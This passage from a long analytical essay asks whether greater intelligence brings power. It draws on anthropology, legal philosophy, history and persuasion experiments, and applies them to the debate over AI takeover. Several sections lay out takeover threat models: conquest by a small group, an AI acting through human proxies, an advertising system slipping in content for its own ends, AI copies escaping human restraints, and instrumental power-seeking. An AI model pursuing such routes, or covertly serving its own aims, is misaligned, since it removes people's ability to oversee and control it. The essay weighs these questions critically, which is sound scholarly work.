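A two-year-old is also a poor stand-in for an adult. Adult humans far surpass chimpanzees in physical reasoning, and the test cannot show whether this comes from years of learning from others or from brains that take longer to mature. Social learning and slower-maturing brains could have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both live in similar conditions, the Sumatran animals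 were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that species with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at learning alone. If so, the contributions of reasoning and culture to human power cannot be cleanly separated. Whiten and Erdal take a similar middle position in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*. They call the cognitive niche "compelling, yet insufficient" as an explanation of how a medium-sized ape came to hunt large animals, and add cooperation, egalitarianism, language and the reading of other minds.

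### Why power came so late

The oldest fossils usually assigned to our species are about 300,000 years old. For most of that time, humans were one large mammal among many. According to Boyd and colleagues, people who behaved like modern humans were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago. They left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago and reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and the far south of South America by 13,000. Farming, cities and engines came later still. In a summary in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *From hominins to humans*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny describes a "major time-lag" between the appearance of modern bodies and later changes in behaviour, which archaeologists are still trying to explain.

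The timing of humans' rise to power is a problem for the fourth premise. If the intelligence of individual humans was enough to give them power over other animals, they should have had that power soon after they became so intelligent. Their brains may have changed later in ways that don't show in fossils, but evolution is much too slow to explain the growth of human power since the Industrial Revolution.

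Knowledge that grows in proportion to itself would also produce a long delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stock of useful knowledge doubled every 10,000 years for 200,000 years. It would grow about a million-fold, but halfway through it would be only about a thousandth of its final size. An observer at that point would have seen an unremarkable animal, even though the ability that made the growth possible had been there from the start. The delay therefore rules out the idea that intelligence brings power quickly and by itself, but it leaves open whether intelligence started the growth.

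Some researchers attribute at least part of the delay to small populations. Most people who copy an expert do slightly worse, but a few do better. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that one of them will improve on the original and be copied by the next generation. If there are too few, nobody may match the expert, and the skill decays. Boyd and colleagues cite Tasmania, where the toolkit became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from Australia, and Pacific islands where people apparently lost canoes, pottery or the bow. Members of the same group have also linked larger populations on Pacific islands to more complex tools.

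Other anthropologists dispute this, arguing that the complexity of foragers' tools is more closely related to climate and the risk of hunger than to population size, and that Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. The case of the Polar Inuit does not settle the argument. They clearly needed their kayaks, but they lost them because an epidemic killed the people who could make them, which could also happen in a larger group if only a few people had the skill. The cultural account does not depend on who is right, since knowledge can accumulate across generations whether or not population size determines how fast.

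### The Stone Age genius and the modern chimpanzee

Grace uses a thought experiment to separate a person's intelligence from the power of the society around them. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other ways of coordinating with millions of strangers. Grace sums up what human intelligence achieves without this inheritance as "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She believes people without their culture would be much like other animals.

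If most of Bob's power comes from his society, she argues, being twice as clever would only let him buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, and would not give him technology twice as good. She concludes the same about machines that are moderately more capable than people.

Alice and Bob, however, are both human. The electronics and the banks would give a chimpanzee in Bob's house almost no power. According to Boyd and colleagues, people have tried earnestly to raise chimpanzees as humans and failed. The capacity for culture comes from the brain, and Boyd and colleagues think the growing stock of knowledge in turn favoured larger brains over the last 500,000 years. So a difference between individual minds does explain why humans inherited this stock and chimpanzees did not. In terms of the earlier model, inherited knowledge and the ability to use it seem to multiply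 rather than add, so a party with almost none of one or the other has very little power.

This reply brings individual intelligence back into the explanation, but in a way that may not support the case for AI takeover. *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a LessWrong post, argues that humans were just intelligent enough to develop complex language, which then let them pool what they learned. Inventing guns and metal cages took this pooled knowledge, not just thought. Language is an enormous advantage over rivals who have none, but a machine would not have that advantage over humans, because humans can already talk.

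No one knows whether there is another such threshold above the human level. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at taking in humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another, the two abilities that explain human success on the cultural account. A system with a large enough advantage in both might surpass people somewhat as people surpass apes. The comparison with apes shows that a similar advantage mattered once, but it does not show that such an advantage over people is possible.

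Unlike Alice, an AI system trained on human writing also starts with much of the knowledge that humans took thousands of generations to build up, so the poverty of a Stone Age genius is weak evidence about its prospects. Grace accepts this, with reservations. One is that people also learn by copying habits and working beside others, and a factory contains knowledge that even its owner could not write down. The Polar Inuit could have described a kayak without being able to build one. But modern manuals are far more detailed than a childhood memory of a kayak, and a machine that worked in factories could pick up much of the rest. Grace's stronger reservation is her earlier one about bad starting positions, since written knowledge is little use to someone who has no rights or whom nobody will listen to.

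### What remains of the fourth premise

On Pinker's account, a large advantage in ability wins because the abler side can devise new methods faster than the other side can respond. Armadillos would need many generations to evolve a defence against smoke, but people can change a password within minutes and a law within months. This supports a narrower version of the fourth premise, that a far more intelligent party prevails if it can also act faster than its opponents adapt. A machine might manage that against people, particularly if it thinks much faster than they do, but unlike humans when they defeated other animals, it would have to outpace opponents who also reason and cooperate.

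On the cultural account, the premise is false for a lone individual. Franklin's sailors starved even though they were vastly more intelligent than the seals under the ice. The premise still holds for a party that can use and add to a large stock of knowledge, against an opponent that cannot. Humans and AI systems would begin with largely the same stock, so greater ability would give a machine a decisive lead only if it made discoveries much faster than people and kept them to itself. Grace expects AI systems that are moderately more capable than humans to do mostly paid work for others, as human households do, instead of building up a private store of knowledge. People would then share in the systems' discoveries.

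## How coalitions, law and markets limit what an able individual can gain

The first rival explanation, levelling, is that other people can see when an able person is seeking power and can resist. Strong enough levelling would keep the ablest from ruling even if people differed as widely as chess ratings suggest.

### Coalitions

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes accepts that some people are plainly stronger or quicker-witted than others. He thinks these differences matter little because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining others who feel threatened by the same man. He considers people equal in the sense that everyone is in danger from everyone else. People can be equal in this sense and still differ widely in intelligence, because a very intelligent person can be poisoned as easily as anyone else.

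Hobbes also claims, less convincingly, that people are more equal in mind than in body. He sets aside science, which he says very few people have, and argues that practical judgment comes from experience, which people gain equally in equal time. He adds, partly as a joke, that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that contentment is the usual sign of a fair division. But people who could not recognise better judgment than their own would be just as content.

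A simple model shows how much protection people gain by acting together. Suppose nine men attack one man at the same time, and he defeats one of them each round. He faces nine attackers in the first round, eight in the second, and so on, so he takes as much damage in total as a single attacker would inflict in 45 rounds. To survive, he must be able to defeat each man more than 45 times as fast as that man alone could defeat him. This protection depends on the nine acting together, because if he could catch them separately and recover between fights, he would only need to be slightly better than each of them.

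Anthropologists have recorded small societies that do act together in this way. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Christopher Boehm (1993) asked why the adult men in many communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people live more or less as political equals, when African great apes have marked hierarchies and so do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states. Earlier explanations mostly relied on circumstances, such as nomads being unable to carry much wealth. Boehm objected that settled farmers and herders can be egalitarian too. He proposed that followers deliberately keep these societies equal by jointly dominating anyone who tries to lead too forcefully.

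His most striking evidence is a set of killings that other anthropologists had described. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a man can kill a bully by stealth at little risk, much as Hobbes imagined. Aboriginal people in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them, and the !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed such men. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. A band can easily kill such a man because nobody has bodyguards or a loyal police force. Where clans feud, killing him is harder because his relatives may take revenge, but his own clan can still do it.

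The men in these accounts were aggressive or disloyal, and nothing suggests that they were unusually clever. The killings are therefore evidence that bands punish domination, but only indirect evidence of how they treat ability. Milder sanctions also target behaviour rather than ability. According to *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025), foragers may ignore, disobey or replace a leader who oversteps, and may mock a hunter who boasts. But they also choose leaders partly for their abilities, so a clever forager can earn respect and a hearing without gaining the right to give orders.

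Thomson and colleagues found six levelling mechanisms in 666 observations from four groups of African hunter-gatherers: moving between camps, open access to resources and information, sharing, informal leadership without coercion, decisions by consensus, and the enforcement of social norms. In three of the groups, people formed coalitions against anyone who behaved as a superior. The fourth group, which invested more labour in food it would get later, used fewer of these mechanisms.

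The researchers chose African foragers because they are among the most egalitarian known. An earlier search of records on foragers worldwide found more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality, though the search terms may have skewed this result. Other anthropologists argue that many prehistoric foragers also lived in settled, stratified societies. So coalitions of equals can restrain an ambitious individual, but they often don't form.

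They do not require a love of equality either. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hadza players could give food to a partner or take it from them. When players started with more than their partner, 41 per cent shared and 30 per cent claimed even more. When they started with less, 59 per cent took from their partner, often more than they needed to make the shares equal. The shares came out roughly equal only when the player began with less, so equality in this game came about because the poorer party could take from the richer one.

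### Law and legitimate authority

A band has to organise itself against each new bully, whereas a state has police and courts ready in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that nobody can force a population to obey unless enough people co-operate willingly. Once they do, officials can use these people's combined strength against the minority who break the rules. A brilliant thief then has to outmatch the police, the courts and the citizens who co-operate with them, as well as the person he wants to rob.

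Patel applies the same idea to rulers. He writes that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and that government gives him a great deal of authority, not because of his brain alone. If a much cleverer person who didn't hold the presidency issued the same orders, nobody would carry them out. That person would first have to win the office, which takes charisma and political skill as well as reasoning.

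This explains where a president's power comes from, but not how someone becomes president. Intelligence could still be a large advantage in winning the office, and the Swedish data suggest that it helps in winning lesser ones. The argument does show that a ruler's power is not proportional to their ability, since a new president gains command of an army within a day without becoming any more intelligent.

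Rulers also depend on other people to tell them the truth. *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (Adam Elkus, The New Atlantis, 2023) describes how Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine almost alone. He had to rely on informants, spies and officers to learn who would fight and who would collaborate. Nobody could safely contradict him, so people at each level reported what their superiors wanted to hear. Elkus concludes that every plan meets resistance from the world, and especially from other people, however clever the planner. Putin is an imperfect example, since a wiser ruler might have arranged to hear bad news. But even a wiser ruler would have had to get the information from people with interests of their own.

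Hart points out that a society can survive even if its law protects only some of its members. Slave owners respected one another's rights but denied them to slaves, and he mentions Nazi Germany and South Africa as later parallels. A dominant group can keep another in permanent subjection if it has the weapons and discipline and its victims cannot organise. Two centuries earlier, David Hume observed in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* that men in many nations had barred women from owning property, which they could do because they had greater bodily force when united. Hume thought women's charm usually broke up this alliance, but when the book was published in 1751, the common law in England gave a husband control of most of his wife's property.

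In slave-owning societies, even the most able slave had less power than the least able master. The institutions that stop an able person from dominating his equals can also create huge inequalities between groups of equal ability. Both effects weaken the link between intelligence and power.

### Inheritance and prior wealth

Property law protects a dull heir's fortune from a clever rival. The Swedish figures allow a rough estimate of how much this can disadvantage someone who starts with nothing. If income kept rising by about 10 per cent with each SD of cognitive ability, a man at +4 SD would earn 46 per cent more than an average man. An average man who inherited ten years' income and invested it at 5 per cent would receive half a year's income every year without working, slightly more than the man at +4 SD gains from his ability.

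The 10 per cent figure understates the benefit of ability. If the true figure were 20 per cent per SD, the genius would earn about twice as much as the average man, who would need to inherit roughly 22 years' income to match him. Fortunes of that size are uncommon, but far more common than ability at +4 SD.

Inheritance makes people less equal, so it is levelling only in a loose sense. In the earlier model, it increases the spread of "everything else" and so lowers the correlation between ability and power. Thomson and colleagues cite a comparison of several kinds of society in which hunter-gatherers passed on little material wealth. Foragers hold back the able mainly by restraining whoever gets ahead, while richer societies also give some people large inherited advantages.

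### Markets

Someone who invents a better engine can profit without overpowering anyone, but the market rarely pays the inventor the full value of the idea. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the ideas and prices fell, so nearly all the rest went to consumers.

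Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. James Watt, who had improved the steam engine a generation earlier, died rich. Parliament had extended his patent to 1800, and his partner, Matthew Boulton, was a wealthy manufacturer. Both Trevithick and Watt were exceptional engineers, but legal protection and a rich ally determined how much of the value of his work Watt could keep.

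However, markets limit individual gains less than Nordhaus's figure might suggest. Someone who keeps 2.2 per cent of the value of a $10 billion innovation receives $220 million. The estimate is an average for a whole economy, so a few innovators could keep a far larger share. It also counts company profits, so a salaried engineer may receive very little of the 2.2 per cent, and the profits may go to an owner who understands nothing about the invention.

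The same would apply to the moderately superhuman AI systems that Grace expects to work for others. Any pay they received would be their main source of power, but a machine trained to do a task doesn't need a wage to motivate it, so the money would probably go to its owners. An AI system could then be worse off than Trevithick, who had the right to own property.

### Whether levelling depends on a small gap

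Both Hart and Hume give reasons to think that these restraints would fail against a party whose advantage was far larger than any person's.

Hart lists "approximate equality" among the facts about human beings that make law both necessary and possible. He means that no one is powerful enough to dominate others for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. People who cannot safely dominate one another have a reason to accept rules that bind everyone. If some people were immensely strong and needed little rest, they might gain much by aggression and little by compromise.

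The same equality makes punishment possible. If lawbreakers were vastly more powerful than everyone else, Hart argues, they might defeat the supporters of the law, and trying to punish them could do as much harm as leaving them alone. The weak would then have to submit to a strong man for protection, on the best terms they could get. Strong men might fight one another occasionally, or keep an uneasy peace because each feared defeat. Hart's real-world example is international relations. States have differed so much in strength that organised punishment was impossible for centuries, and law covered only matters that no state considered vital.

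Hume imagines creatures living among us who can reason but are so much weaker in body and mind that they cannot resist us or make us regret anything we do to them. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice and property would not apply. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our kindness would protect them. In his view, rules of justice exist because they are useful to all the parties, and here they would not benefit the stronger one.

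Hume's reason for this is open to dispute. Many philosophers think justice protects the weak most of all, and his creatures would still be wronged if someone robbed them. But an argument about power depends only on his prediction that people who can't make a stronger party worse off can't make it respect their rights. That prediction is plausible whatever one thinks about the moral question.

If Hart and Hume are right, levelling and the narrow range of human intelligence seem to be parts of one explanation. The ablest people do not rule because others combine to restrain them, and others can do so because no individual is too far ahead. The explanatory version of the narrow-range reply would then be partly correct, though it omits the institutions that restrain able people.

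But "narrow" has to mean something different here from what it meant in the comparison of chess ratings and test scores. Hart writes that people differ in strength and agility, and "even more in intellectual capacity". His approximate equality concerns what a person can do to others without their help. By that measure the human range is narrow, because the best chess player in the world is no better than a beginner at fighting off ten people. So Grace could be right that people differ widely in performance, and Hart right that they are roughly equal in the respect that matters for law. In the simple fight, the restraints hold until someone passes the 45-fold mark, and human differences in raw effectiveness seldom come near it.

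Approximate equality gives people the means to resist domination, but they still have to organise. The slaves in Hart's examples were the natural equals of their owners, and no coalition protected them.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas challenge the idea that levelling lasts as long as the gap in ability is small. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Both faced societies of millions, and no evidence shows that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered.

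In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued from these cases that a small group can take over a much larger society with a fairly modest advantage in technology and experience. The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. They had already conquered Caribbean islands, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done in Mexico, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders. On this view, an AI system might similarly take power without being vastly more capable than the rest of the world combined.

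The obvious objection is that disease helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. Kokotajlo replies with his third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized major ports around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century. People there had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, so epidemics gave him no comparable help. But taking ports by sea is a smaller achievement than conquering an inland empire.

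Historians such as Matthew Restall object that most of the soldiers on the Spanish side were Indigenous. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought beside fewer than a thousand Spaniards. Many came from Tlaxcala, whose people had resisted the Aztecs for generations and saw a chance to bring them down. Pizarro arrived just after Atahualpa had won a civil war against his half-brother, and peoples who resented Inca rule joined the Spanish. The conquests also took longer than is often assumed, since an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

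Using Cortés as an example also introduces selection bias, since historians remember him because he won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 similarly armed men, and only four survived. A fair estimate of how often small, well-armed groups conquer large societies would have to count such failures.

The objections explain how the conquests happened, but they don't show that approximate equality gives the protection it is supposed to give. Aztec warriors were able to kill Spaniards, and killed hundreds when they drove Cortés out of the city in the summer of 1520. But the Tlaxcalans didn't join them in a coalition against the Spaniards, because they saw the Aztec empire as the dangerous power. As Hobbes would have predicted, they joined a confederacy against the empire instead. The Spaniards benefited, and their allies became subjects of the Spanish crown. A newcomer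 can therefore gain control by joining an existing conflict as well as by overpowering everyone.

Hume mentions the treatment of American Indians just after describing his helpless creatures. He took European superiority for granted, but he wrote that it "tempted us to imagine" that Indians were to Europeans as animals are to people, and led Europeans to abandon justice and even humanity in treating them. The conquerors partly imagined this gap, since their victims could reason, resist and feel resentment as well as anyone. These abilities did little to protect the victims once they could no longer do the conquerors enough harm to deter them.

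Cortés and Pizarro helped to destroy empires, but other Spaniards, who had the same weapons and knew the same tactics, could still restrain them. The crown soon took the government of Mexico away from Cortés and later appointed a viceroy. In 1541, followers of a rival conquistador's son broke into Pizarro's palace in Lima and killed him.

These cases do not support either side of the dispute about intelligence very directly. They count against the critic's view that existing societies will keep in check any newcomer that is not overwhelmingly superior. They do not support the claim that intelligence brings power, because the newcomers and the societies they entered differed in other ways but, as far as anyone knows, not in intelligence.

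### Which restraints carry over to AI

An AI system begins without most of the rights that people use to gain power, which is the bad starting position Grace has in mind. A person's power depends heavily on roles such as citizen, employee or president, and people may choose to give AI systems much weaker roles.

Employers also have reason to be more cautious about AI systems than about most human employees because, as Grace notes, people do not understand these systems well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. If a person with ordinary software can do a job nearly as well, an employer may prefer that to a slightly better system that might have aims of its own. So people would initially have little trust in a machine that sought power, and on Patel's account trust is one of the main components of power.

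A coalition against such a machine could also use machines. Grace argues that the machine should be compared with people who have the best available AI tools, which makes its advantage smaller than it looks. Elkus makes a similar point about deception, and adds that people are already good at outwitting software that manages them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have co-ordinated to trigger the higher fares that the companies' algorithms set when cars are scarce. But those algorithms were not designed to anticipate such co-ordination, and a more capable system might anticipate it.

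Lacking legal rights also restrains a machine less if it can find a person to act for it. A company can own property and sign contracts, and a director who follows an AI system's advice on every decision gives the system much of the benefit of those rights without any change in the law. Grace mentions a smaller example, in which a system used to write advertisements slips in material that serves its own purposes. Cortés similarly had no standing in Mexico until the Tlaxcalans decided he was useful to them.

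The restraints on individuals depend on features of human life that an AI system may not share. Hobbes's argument applies to people because they can be killed, and Hart's strongest man is vulnerable because he sleeps. Prison and fines deter people because people have bodies to lock up and money to lose. Death ends most personal power within a few decades, and it ended Stalin's rule when nobody around him had dared to. A system running as many copies in different places would have no single body to attack, would not need sleep, and would not grow old.

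An AI system could need allies less than a human ruler does. A ruler must persuade thousands of people to fight, collect taxes and pass on information, and each of them can refuse or lie. One reader of Patel's essay thinks power among humans goes to those best placed to direct other people because no one person has all the abilities a large project requires, a limit that copies of one AI system might not share. For now, AI systems need human co-operation at least as much as a dictator does, because people supply their chips and electricity and can switch them off.

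AI systems could weaken levelling among humans before any of those systems sought power for itself. The foragers Boehm describes could kill a bully because he had no bodyguards, and in Hart's account, rulers need enough willing supporters. Someone who controlled AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police and tax collectors would need far fewer supporters, and would not have to be especially intelligent.

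Hart's picture of rival strong men suggests that several AI systems with different aims and similar strength might hold one another in check, and might even agree on rules for doing so. People would not necessarily benefit, since slave owners also had rules among themselves and still kept slaves. Slaves sometimes rebelled, and in Haiti they won, partly because they matched their owners in ability and greatly outnumbered them. People would not match much more capable machines in ability, and might not outnumber them if the machines were easy to copy.

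## Which abilities bring power, and where greater intelligence stops helping

Levelling is one explanation of why very intelligent people seldom rule. Another is that power depends on something other than tested intelligence. Some critics say that it takes social and political skill, which written tests do not measure. Others, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, say that power goes to people who want it. Patel adds that AI companies train their systems for technical work, and that nobody comes to rule by doing technical work. A further objection is that reasoning helps people gain power, but stops helping not far above the best human level.

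### Political skill

Organisational psychologists use "political skill" to mean the ability to understand people at work and to influence them. The standard measure, published by Gerald Ferris and colleagues in 2005, is a questionnaire in which employees rate how well they read other people, win them over, build networks and come across as sincere. People with high scores tend to do better in their careers, and the scores are almost unrelated to general mental ability. Political skill therefore seems to be an ability that helps people rise and has little to do with intelligence, as the critics' argument requires.

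But the employees are rating themselves, and research on emotional intelligence suggests that this matters a great deal. People's ratings of their own emotional skill barely correlate with their scores on cognitive tests. When they have to solve problems, such as identifying the emotion in a face, the correlation is usually between 0.2 and 0.3. A test that required people to demonstrate political skill might show a similar correlation.

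The heads of the largest firms stood out more in the Swedish interview ratings, which do not rely on self-assessment, than on the written test. So the critics are probably right that power depends on social abilities that are partly separate from tested intelligence. That would help to explain why the best mathematicians do not run countries. It is reassuring about AI only if systems built for other work do not acquire these abilities too.

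### AI systems against expert persuaders

In 2022 Barak and Edelman doubted that greater intelligence would make an AI system much better at manipulating people. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that being more intelligent helps little. Researchers have since tested AI systems against people who persuade professionally or as a sport.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted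 with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table shows how much each group changed opinions on average, compared with the non-political chat, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

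| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The last row compares them with AI in that second study only. By the same comparison, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. The best of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect 4 points below the AI average.

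The AI systems won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human message length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

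A fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These results weaken Patel's argument that training for technical work leaves AI systems without the skills that bring power. General-purpose models given written instructions were more persuasive than specialists. But the models only tied with the debaters at equal speed, which suggests that their advantage came from producing facts quickly, not from understanding people better.

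The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If a campaign held one AI conversation with every tenth voter, the effect on average opinion would therefore be about 0.2 points after the same interval. AI could hold far more conversations than human canvassers, but nobody yet knows whether repeating them would make the effect last.

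Changing a stranger's opinion of a policy is also a small part of gaining power. Someone who wants to rule must win over particular people, such as generals, party officials and financial backers, who have their own interests and may already trust somebody else. The experiments did not cover persuasion between acquaintances, face-to-face meetings or decisions with more than £1 at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues find the consequences hard to predict. Influence could go to whoever can deploy the best systems, or to the companies that supply them, but cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. In each case the power would go to people who would not have to be especially intelligent.

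### The desire for power

In 2023 LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, wrote that the debate about existential risk wrongly equates intelligence with dominance. According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he said the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. He argued that evolution gave some social animals a drive to dominate, and that the strength of this drive in a person is unrelated to their intelligence. He expects advanced AI systems to resemble staff who are smarter than the politician they work for and mostly have no wish to take over.

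LeCun had made a similar case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Their example is the Asian elephant. Females live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. They conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The anthropologist John Tooby, in a 2015 essay that UCSB (2023) reproduces, thinks people imagine AI systems struggling for dominance because people's primate ancestors did. He thinks the danger comes from humans who want to dominate others and have ever better tools for doing it.

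Motive probably explains part of the original observation, since nobody becomes prime minister without wanting to, but it cannot explain much on its own. Members of Sweden's parliament average 0.84 SD above the population in ability. Suppose the parties always gave the 349 seats to the ablest people who wanted one, and that wanting a seat was unrelated to ability. Members would then average 0.84 SD above the population only if about 735 people in the whole country wanted a seat, but thousands stand at every election. Either the ablest people are much less interested than everyone else, or the parties also select for other things.

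The motive objection, that the most able people rarely seek power, also undermines another argument that critics make from the same observation. Critics can use powerless physicists to argue that intelligence does not make people ambitious, or that it does not help ambitious people gain power. But the more the physicists' lack of power is due to a lack of ambition, the less it shows about how much power they could get by trying, and so the less it supports the second argument.

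The usual reply to LeCun is that a system could seek power without enjoying it. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a LessWrong post, argues that control over others is useful for many goals, so a machine might seek it as a means. One commenter wrote that people have no instinct to poison ants but do it when ants get into the house. Another had run several companies and wanted only to do the job well, never to dominate anyone. The post also objects to comparing AI systems to loyal staff, because dictators often start out as somebody's assistant.

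Grace thinks this reply skips a step. Controlling the world would help with nearly any goal, but gaining control is so hard that for most goals it is not worth attempting. She says, for example, that taking over the universe might help her find romance but would be an absurd plan. An AI system might find a takeover easier than she would, but the question is whether it would be easy enough for the plan to make sense. The answer also depends on how far ahead the system's goals extend. A system that cares only about winning its current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources.

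So a system could seek power without a drive to dominate, but the usefulness of power for some goal would not be enough of a motive. The system's goals would also have to extend far enough into the future, and its chance of success would have to be high enough, to make the attempt worthwhile.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

A system's motives are also central to a philosophical objection to the case for AI risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligent machine might care only about making paperclips. They accept both premises but argue that each is true for only one kind of intelligence, and that the two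 kinds are different.

Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis holds for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. A chess program has this ability, and playing better does not make it question whether chess is worthwhile. But a program confined to the chessboard is no threat to humanity, however well it plays. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, that people might switch it off, and that it could win more often by interfering with its opponents. A machine that can reason about matters outside its task in this way has general intelligence, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would not also ask whether winning at chess matters more than human lives.

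They compare a foot soldier with the commander of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the commander has to decide which problem needs solving as the battle changes, and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine dangerous enough to defeat humanity would have to think like the commander, and that something that thinks like that can also reconsider its own aims.

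This alleged ambiguity differs from the one between test scores and the ability to achieve goals. Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligence could achieve its goals, but question whether it would keep a destructive one.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maker could think about ethics at least as well as people do. But it would have to judge whether another goal was better by its only standard, the number of paperclips. Switching to protecting ecosystems would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. He allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine threatening to destroy it unless it changed its goal, and offering a mountain of paperclips in return. It would then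 accept, but still for the sake of paperclips.

Müller and Cannon objected that on the standard account a machine can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but cannot think "Killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström answers that it can consider both thoughts but will accept only those it judges to be true. Similarly, greater intelligence makes a person less likely to believe that the moon is made of cheese. For a machine that values only wins, "negative utility" means fewer wins, and killing people might not reduce them.

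Häggström admits that his reasoning could fail if three contested claims are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them must act on them. He also admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the dispute.

His reply rebuts the claim that a general intelligence must abandon destructive goals, since one can understand a moral argument perfectly and remain unmoved by it. But he describes a machine with one precise goal behind everything it does, and real systems may not be like that. Grace describes a range from thermostats to perfect maximisers, with people somewhere in between. A system could make a shop more profitable in ordinary circumstances without ever looking for strange new ways to make money. If AI systems turn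 out like this, they may be intelligent enough to seek power without consistently tending to do so.

### Why reasoning may pay less over longer periods

Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that AI systems will far surpass people in many fields, and that some will even plan years ahead. They doubt that such planners would have much advantage over people with their own AI tools, because good reasoning helps less the further ahead someone tries to predict. Detailed computer models beat simple rules at forecasting the weather over the next few days. Further ahead, their lead shrinks until nothing beats the average for the time of year. They think economies, companies and countries behave similarly, because so many people affect the outcome and each of them is hard to predict.

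A simple calculation shows how quickly the benefit could shrink. In a chaotic system, small errors grow at a roughly constant rate. If errors double every d days, a forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(E/e)

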